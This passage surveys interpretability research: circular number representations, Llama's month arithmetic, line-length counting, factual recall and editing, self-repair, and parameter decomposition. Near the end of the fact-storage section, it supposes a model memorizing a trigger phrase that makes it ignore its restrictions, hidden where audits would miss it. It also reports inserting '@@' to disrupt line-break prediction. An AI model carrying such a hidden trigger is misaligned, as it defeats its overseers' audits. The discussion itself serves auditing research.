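Networks that embed numbers in circles can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59, and both learned circular embeddings. The standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock, while a transformer with fixed attention used a different method, the Pizza.

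The Clock has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which attention can do because its strength also depends on the input. With fixed attention, the network could not easily multiply, so it averaged the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8, 5 + 10 and 1 + 2 all equal 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees, close to the edge. The midpoint of 5 and 10 is at the same angle but much closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is directly opposite, at 45 degrees. All pairs that sum to 3 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint, which requires absolute values that ReLU neurons can easily compute.

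The score for candidate c becomes

|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero for numbers opposite each other on the circle, so the Pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Adding circles with different spacing helps. The Pizza network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

The extra factor gave Zhong and colleagues a way to distinguish the algorithms. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were in the Pizza network, but not in the Clock network. When they kept one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so a researcher who saw the circles and accepted a reasonably good fit would have identified the wrong algorithm.

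Other networks in the study learned solutions without circles, and some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. The number of circles also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, one-layer networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

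### How Llama adds six months to August

Large language models also arrange months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than by moving round the circle. When asked which month is six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

To find where the model does the addition, the researchers searched each layer for a small subspace that held one variable, such as the starting month. They tested each subspace by replacing its contents with those from another prompt and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the starting month or the number of months to add worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points,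 while replacing the answer now worked every time. At the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

The strongest evidence comes from swapping sums between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February". Across such tests, it was about as accurate as it normally is on months. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. If the model had computed the month by moving around a circle of twelve, those numbers would have been the same. The model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

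The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the swaps from questions it got wrong, the internal sum was still correct (30 in this example), so the error came from converting the sum back into a month.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a May 2026 article on the same research, describes how Llama represents numbers on a group of circles, each of which records a remainder. The number 14 is at position 0 on a circle of 2, position 4 on circles of 5 and 10, and position 14 on circles of 20, 50 and 100. Addition happens separately on each circle. On the circle of 5, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The small circles probably make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring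 wrong answers. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an article on a personal website, describes an independent reproduction of the probes that find these circles.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form a separate cluster for each circle. Llama's neurons also multiply two dot products, which the neurons in Nanda's network could not do. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 use one dot product to read the starting point and the other to read the number to add.

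The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the answer by moving the sum along them, which is why Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers also did not study how the model converts 14 into February, and they tested only one model, on questions that count forwards.

The month circle is still part of the process. Engels and colleagues showed that models read the starting day or month from such circles, and Llama can read the month this way and then convert it into a number. But guessing the algorithm from the month circle would have given the wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues needed causal tests to find the right layer and subspace before the shapes there became informative. Earlier work on number circles also helped them know what to look for, and Goodfire writes that the company would not have discovered the mechanism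 without that work.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies a task that language models learn from ordinary text. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a document, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to predict when a line will end, although its input is tokens with no character counts. In the main example, the maximum is 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model has to start a new line.

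Haiku represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. For counts from 1 to 150, the average activations form a twisting path, and six dimensions contain 95% of its variance. Ten latents from a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the path, such as 35 to 55 characters. A linear probe also explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a good linear probe does not show that a quantity is represented along a straight line.

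The curve is useful because attention heads can rotate it. Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at the tokens that end them, on a second curve. Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles, with 2 degrees for each character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. The dot product of a count i and a width k is largest when they are equal. If a head first rotates the counts by an angle φ, the dot product becomes

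cos(2(k − i) − φ)

with all angles in degrees. With φ = 16, this is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width. On a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would have no peak at any particular distance.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of attention heads. Before a head applies its matrices, the best-matching directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

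One of these heads alone cannot measure how many characters remain in the line. The first one found gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. A single head can add little curvature of its own, so the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others. Together, three heads with different rotations give a distinct output for each number of remaining characters. Later in the network, this number and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

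Two interventions tested whether the model uses the count. Removing the subspace containing the curve made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly affected them otherwise. Replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, in only the six dimensions containing the curve, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A further test used the mechanism to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt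 the prediction more.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The curve was less clear in GPT-2, which also predicted fewer than 20% of line breaks correctly. The position was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18 of these models, whereas in Haiku it is already present in the first two layers. T-Tech used probes and did not change the activations, so the replication is evidence that the curve exists, but not that attention heads rotate it.

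### A shape calculated in advance

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) calculated the shape before looking for it, whereas researchers in the cases above found a shape and then worked out its purpose.

The theory concerns sequences from a source with hidden states. Suppose a machine is always in state A, B or C, and each state outputs its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. An ideal predictor can't see the state, but it can track the probability of each one. These three probabilities are its belief state. They add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle.

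If the predictor starts with equal probabilities and receives an "a", its belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the machine then has a 5% chance of switching to each of the other states, the belief becomes (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). Every letter shifts the belief in this way, mapping the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. For some sources, the points the predictor can reach after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales.

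The researchers trained transformers on sequences from a source with three hidden states. They then found a two-dimensional linear projection of the final residual stream that closely matched the calculated fractal. The match is impressive because the theory specified the shape in detail. But it shows only that the belief states can be read from the activations, and doesn't identify which weights update them after each letter.

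The theory applies to any source with hidden states, so it is more general than an account of addition. To calculate the shape, though, researchers need to know the states and the probabilities of moving between them. They knew these for the artificial source because they chose them, but nobody knows them for human writing.

### How the cases do on the four tests

The cases differ most in coverage and in how directly researchers tested the algorithm.

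| Case | Coverage | Best evidence of faithfulness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Most of a one-layer network, on every input | Formulas can replace 433 of 512 neurons | The remaining neurons |
| Llama's addition | One step in one layer | Sums can be swapped between tasks | How 14 becomes February |
| Line breaks | Several stages of one behaviour | Changing the count changes the line break | How the model combines the widths of earlier lines |
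| Belief states | The final activations of a small network | A projection matches the calculated shape | How the network updates its beliefs |

None of these studies shows that a network has only one correct map. The Clock and the Pizza occur in different networks, so they are evidence against universality, but each network could still have a single correct map. The line-break case bears more directly on this because Gurnee and colleagues describe the same network in two ways, first as latents and the connections between them, and then as curves and rotations. They consider both descriptions accurate, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error.

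The computation is much easier to understand when described in terms of curves than in terms of latents. The curves can be described with a rotation that works for every line width. Splitting each curve among several latents instead requires a long list of connections between particular counts and particular widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax", and describing the curves directly reduces it.

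### What made these cases tractable

In every case, the relevant variable was a number, a position or a known set of probabilities, and it took up only a few dimensions. Researchers could label it for as many inputs as they liked. They also knew the correct output, so they could predict the effect of each intervention.

Knowing the mathematics of the task helped just as much. The identities behind the Clock are centuries old, and later work proved that this kind of solution maximizes the gap between the correct answer's score and the other answers' scores. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but without the right theory, their solution seemed to need almost every possible frequency and looked hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that researchers had analysed it with a tool suited to addition.

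Modulo 7, every number except zero is a power of 3. Raising 3 to the powers 0 through 5 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 1 and 4, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size, the network's representation again consists of a few frequencies, and the network multiplies by adding angles. Someone who didn't know about exponents would not have found this simple geometry.

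Researchers may not know which variable to look for, even when it is simple. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaks with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They did not know that the model represents the line width and the current count separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned this from attribution graphs, so their geometric account depended on the sparse dictionaries used to build those graphs.

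Nobody has measured how much of a language model's behaviour meets these conditions. Dates, quantities and positions in a text are good candidates, and models use them in many tasks. But many behaviours, such as refusing a request or judging an argument, have no obvious variable to plot and no agreed theory of the correct answer. The line-break study contains both kinds of computation. The number of characters left has a clear geometric description, but the model also has to predict that the next word is "aluminum", and Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on latents for that part.

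## Knowledge spread across many weights, heads and layers

A network can add any two numbers by the same few steps, but it has to memorize facts such as Paris being the capital of France, because it can't calculate them. It may spread a single fact over many weights, attention heads and layers, which is called distributed storage. This is a different obstacle from superposition, which concerns overlapping directions.

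Suppose three layers each add 1 to the score of "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, and "Lyon" has a score of 2. "Paris" scores higher only because all three layers contribute. This can happen even if no feature directions overlap, yet examining a single layer would not reveal a part that produces the answer. A network can split other operations in the same way, such as an attention computation across several heads.

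### How a transformer completes "The capital of France is"

In this prompt, "France" is the subject, "capital" is the relation and "Paris" is the attribute the model has to supply. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They found that the models recall the attribute in three steps.

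First, the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, here "France". Geva and colleagues saw this by converting the stream at that token into scores for words. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, on average, nearly half of a subject's 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

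Attention moves information about the relation into the last position, "is". Attention heads in higher layers then use this information to extract the matching attribute from the position of "France". When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject across several middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

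The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions, so it doesn't explain all of them. The heads' weights often contained mappings from subjects to attributes, so the heads did more than copy. A model may therefore store part of the "France–Paris" association in its early MLPs and part in its later heads.

Model families differ in whether factual recall depends more on attention or MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) removed the outputs of attention and MLP layers in turn. Recall depended mostly on early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but on early attention layers in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Neither the size of the MLPs nor the number of heads explained the difference. At least one of the DeepSeek models was built on Qwen, so the two families are not fully independent evidence.

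### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had earlier suggested a simpler picture. It introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations at one position and layer to their values from the first run. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, those activations carried information it needed.

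Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

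They tested this by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The memory receives a vector k that identifies the subject and returns Wk, which contains its attributes. To insert a false fact, ROME searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix. In simplified form, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

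With this change, W′k = v, and the output for any input at right angles to k stays the same. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

If such an edit overwrites the stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no relationship between the tracing results and the success of edits. The correlation was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

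Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. The fact that edits work in almost any layer is also a reason not to infer where a fact is stored from where it can be edited. Every layer adds to the same stream, so an edited layer can supply a signal for the new answer that outweighs the old one without erasing the fact from wherever the model had stored it. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

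### A failed attempt to explain the lookup

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out how individual neurons look up a fact. They studied a narrow case: the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia had to predict whether an athlete plays basketball, baseball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine the two tokens.

The team located the lookup fairly well. Early attention layers combine the parts of the name, and five MLP layers then add the sport to the residual stream, where a dot product can extract it. Keeping only this part of the model still gave the right sport for 86% of a selected set of athletes. But the team could not explain how the neurons in those five layers look up the sport.

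The evidence contradicted two simple explanations. Many neurons depended on earlier neurons to recognize a combination of names, so they did not each do it in a single step. A probe also became steadily more accurate from layer to layer at predicting the sport of athletes it was not trained on. This contradicted the explanation that the first layers give each athlete an arbitrary code that later layers look up, because the probe would then be unable to predict the sport until the lookup began. The team also studied small networks that memorized random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to explain, although the researchers knew all the data.

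The team gave up after six or seven months of full-time work and recommended treating the lookup as a black box. The study had only 1,500 facts to constrain theories about some 50,000 neurons, and a different method might still succeed. But there was little reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so there is no general rule for the model to learn, and training can produce any set of weights that gives the right answers.

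### Storing the facts in the embeddings

More recent work shows that a lookup can have a simple structure if the network learns its embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. The trained networks stored all of a subject's attributes in its embedding and used the MLP to select the requested one.

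For example, an embedding might encode a country's capital in its first two numbers and its language in the last two, with France as (1, 0, 0, 1). To select the capital, the network adds the vector for the relation "capital", (0, 0, −1, −1), which gives (1, 0, −1, 0). A ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0), leaving only the code for Paris. The same MLP works for every country because it contains no information about any of them.

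Ravfogel and colleagues tested this account by freezing the trained MLP, inventing new random facts and calculating embeddings to represent them. The MLP retrieved many of the new facts without further training. When they instead trained networks with fixed random embeddings, the MLP and attention weights had to store the facts. Memorizing 16 relations then required at least 512 dimensions, compared with 128 when the embeddings could change.

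This moves the facts to a more convenient place but doesn't compress them, and the total number of parameters stays about the same. Large language models also cannot rely on embeddings alone, because many names consist of several tokens. In five pretrained models, linear probes read a subject's attributes best about 50% to 80% of the way through the layers. On a standard set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes picked the exact answer token 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers did not change these models' activations, so the probes do not show that the models use the same selection method. Even if they do, earlier layers must first assemble the attributes, which is the step the Google DeepMind team could not work out.

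Engineers can also build a separate store of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) used MLPs that hold a set of facts in close to the smallest possible number of parameters. Transformers could recall facts from these MLPs with over 99% accuracy, on a measure designed to exclude facts memorized in attention. But these transformers had several changes to their architecture, including the removal of the residual connections that let every layer of an ordinary transformer add to a shared stream.

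Questions that combine facts may lead a network to store the same fact more than once. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, it must find the wife before it can look up her mother. In one of Ravfogel and colleagues' constructions, every layer has its own copy of the whole table of facts. In another, each subject's embedding contains the answer to every possible chain of relations, which means 256 answers for two-step chains with 16 relations. A model that writes out the intermediate answer needs neither the extra copies nor the stored chain answers, because it can use the same table again for the next step.

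### When later layers make up for a missing part

Researchers often use ablation, which removes parts of a network, to find which parts a fact depends on, but the remaining parts can compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, the answer's score fell by less than the layer had directly contributed. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since removing a layer could also disrupt later ones.

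In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that such self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

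In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair, meaning that the correct token's score fell by less than the head had contributed. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the score even rose after a head was removed.

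Part of this repair comes from rescaling and doesn't need any later head or neuron to respond. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, one head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing that head enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

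A small drop after a single ablation can therefore mean that the part does little or that other parts compensated for it. If two heads can replace each other, both will look unimportant until someone removes them together. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs to test and 166 million groups of three. Large drops, such as the one after Feucht and colleagues removed Llama's addition neurons, are more trustworthy because self-repair would only have made them smaller.

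Researchers can partly avoid the problem of self-repair by holding all later components at their original values, but this measures only the ablated component's direct contribution and misses any information it supplies for later layers to process. Because no layers are removed in ordinary use, a map of ordinary runs could leave out self-repair, but anyone checking that map by ablation would have to account for it.

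### How long a complete list of facts would be

Even if researchers could locate every fact, there is a limit on how short their account could be. If facts follow no pattern, an exact description of them needs about as many bits as the facts themselves. In the task studied by Ravfogel and colleagues, each of R relations pairs N subjects with N attributes at random, so there are (N!)^R possible tables. Specifying one of them takes about

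R × N × log₂(N/e) bits

where e is about 2.718. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, this is about 690,000 bits. A better choice of directions, curves or components can make the table easier to read, but for almost all such tables it cannot make an exact description much shorter.

Two measurements indicate how much a language model can memorize. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if training repeated each fact often enough. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

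At these rates, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. A fact that picks one of 4,096 possible attributes takes 12 bits, so the model could hold roughly 170 to 300 billion such facts. Reading 170 billion facts at one per second would take more than 5,000 years. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is four to eight times as much as the facts.

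This estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of any real model. It extrapolates from much smaller models that researchers trained until they could store no more. Real facts also follow patterns, such as most people born in France speaking French, so they take less information to describe. And a large model uses some of its capacity for general skills. But even if arbitrary facts took up only 1% of the lower figure, there would still be more than a billion of them.

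### Describing the table without its entries

A map might only need to describe where the facts are stored, what selects one and how later layers use it. The facts themselves could stay in the network, where anyone can look one up by running the model. For the networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, this description would be short. The embeddings hold the attributes, and the MLP selects one according to the relation. The experiment with new facts supports this description, because the selection rule kept working after the researchers had replaced every stored fact.

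This reply depends on separating the rule from the entries, which nobody has done for the five layers in Pythia. Researchers can record which sport those layers return for each known athlete, but without a rule they cannot predict what the layers will do with an untested input.

A short rule can also fail to predict a model's mistakes. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their networks too few dimensions for 16 relations, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model gave "French" as the capital of France. The selection rule explains why such errors occur, but predicting which questions will produce them also requires knowing how the attributes in each embedding overlap, which depends on the entries.

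The reply is weakest when a single entry matters a lot. A model could memorize a phrase that makes it ignore its usual restrictions, and the phrase might take up a tiny part of a table with trillions of bits. A map that describes the table only by its rule would omit the phrase and lose almost no measured coverage. To find the phrase, an auditor would have to search the entries themselves and be able to recognize a dangerous one.

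## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

Most of the methods so far start from activations. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its research on weights compares activations to a model's thoughts, which do not by themselves explain the computations that produce them.

Transcoders imitate a layer's computation with a different and usually much wider network, so it is hard to turn a finding about a latent into a precise change to the layer's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that the wider network can compute things the original layer could not, and so may reach the same output in another way. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the original weights into parts that add up to those weights. Any selection of these parts gives weights that the original architecture could have had.

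### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = the sum of u_c v_cᵀ over all components c

A rank-one matrix takes the dot product of the activations with a reading direction v and writes the result along a writing direction u. Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one matrix a subcomponent, because several from different weight matrices might belong to one larger mechanism. They could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them, so each one can count as a parameter component.

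Suppose a layer's matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and every input lies along either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The layer turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), and (1, −1) into (2, −2). The table lists four possible components.

| Component | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| C | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
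| D | (0, 1) and (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |

W can be split into A + B or C + D. C and D separate the columns of W, and the layer needs both for every input. It needs only one of A and B for any given input, so they are better candidates for separate mechanisms. Looking at individual weights would not have revealed A and B, because each of the four entries of W is partly A and partly B.

VPD can use more components than a matrix has rows or columns. This lets it find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

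### Finding the components that an input needs

VPD trains the components together with a second network, the causal-importance function. This network takes the model's activations and predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each component at each token. If g is 0, fully or partly removing the component should not change the output. If g is 1, the output depends on the component.

A minimality loss sums g^p over all components, where g is a component's importance. This pushes training towards a split in which few components matter at once. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, four components with an importance of 0.25 each add a total of 0.25 to the loss, less than the 1 added by a single component with an importance of 1. At p = 0.4, the four add 2.3 and the single component still adds 1, so the loss is lower when the work is concentrated in one component.

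The minimality loss alone does not prevent a component from doing two unrelated jobs on different inputs. A further penalty therefore makes the loss slightly higher for one component that matters on half of all tokens than for two that each matter on a quarter. Another penalty limits the size of the remainder, which is the difference between W and the sum of the components.

To check the predicted importances, VPD multiplies each component by a mask

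m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the component stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the component may be present, absent or partly present. The model's output should stay about the same for every choice of r. VPD measures the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

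### Why the ablations have to be hostile

The two-by-two matrix shows why removing all the unimportant components together is not enough. A misleading split that also adds up to W could contain two copies of A, one supposedly for the input (1, 1) and the other for (2, 2), along with B and a remainder that has (−2, −2) in both rows and cancels the extra copy of A.

| Parts kept for the input (1, 1) | Output |
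|---|---|
| All four | (4, 4) |
| The first copy only | (4, 4) |
| Both copies, without the remainder | (8, 8) |

The second copy is spurious, but this is visible only in the last row. Such duplication is the weight equivalent of the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. In the extreme case, a decomposition could contain one component for every training example, and so reproduce every output without describing how the network works.

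Random ablations would reveal only part of this error. If r is random for the second copy and the remainder, each output number is off by about 1.3 on average, compared with 4 for the worst choice of r. VPD trains on both random ablations and ablations chosen by an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts r step by step to change the output as much as possible.

The adversary is the main difference from two earlier methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), along with the network with 50 neurons for 100 functions. Each APD component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, replaced these with rank-one pieces and tested them with random ablations. It worked on slightly larger models than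 APD and better identified the known mechanisms of toy networks. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that when a decomposition was trained with random ablations alone, an adversary could still find combinations of ablations that did far more damage than random ones.

An adversary with complete freedom over what to ablate would be too strict a test. Suppose that 10,000 unused components each shift a score by 0.001, half up and half down, so that the shifts cancel when all the components are present. An adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the score by 5, even though the components contribute nothing except interference. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic flaws and cannot exploit the noise in one text.

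### Ten thousand components in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They decomposed 24 matrices with about 28 million weights in total, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 components, but only 9,972 remained alive after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered for a given token.

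To see how much these components account for, the researchers ran the model with different selections of them.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
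| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 corresponds to 5.3%. Most of a model's training goes into improvements this small. With only the important components, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training.

The decomposition fails when the adversary searches for long enough. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the two outputs no longer resembled each other. So some components with a predicted importance of zero do affect the output in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition more robust, but they don't know how much robustness a faithful map needs.

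VPD describes the weights as a set of components. Only a small part of this description matters at a time, and many of the components have a recognizable role. One component in an attention layer, for instance, matters on words like "and", "or" and "but". The description is not shorter than the weights, however. Each component consists of two directions with 1,536 to 3,840 numbers between them, so the live components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights.

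### How the components compare with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. This comparison gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained another set of transcoders on the final output.

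When the transcoders received the original model's activations, as they had in training, they raised the loss by as little as 0.23 with 16 active latents per layer, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder received activations containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does.

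VPD also showed little splitting. In a transcoder dictionary with about 4,000 latents, 57% had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large. With the same increase in size, only 2.7% of VPD's components had more than one match, and the number of live components hardly changed. Dictionary size therefore affects the level of detail less in VPD than in transcoders.

However, repeated runs did not produce the same components. Between runs that differed only in their random start, the best-matching writing directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Transcoders trained the usual way, one per layer, reached 0.81.

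### Attention spread over several heads

Attribution graphs usually take attention patterns as given. VPD can split the attention weights in the same way as any others. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at an earlier one. If one splits the matrices that produce queries and keys, the head's score becomes a sum over pairs of components, each contributing

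(v_q · x) × (u_q · u_k) × (v_k · y)

where x and y are the activations at the current and the earlier token. The matrices for all the heads in a layer sit side by side, so one component can write to several heads at once. The middle factor uses only the part of each writing direction that belongs to the head in question.

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, that head is in the second layer and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query component, which matters on 97% of tokens, and one key component, which matters on almost 100%. When they removed this query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query components had little effect. The pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads, so a map that assigned the behaviour to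 a single head would have missed part of it.

The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This mechanism is crude and often responds to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. For all three behaviours, the researchers explained where the attention goes but not what later layers do with the information it carries.

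### Six components that seem to explain an answer

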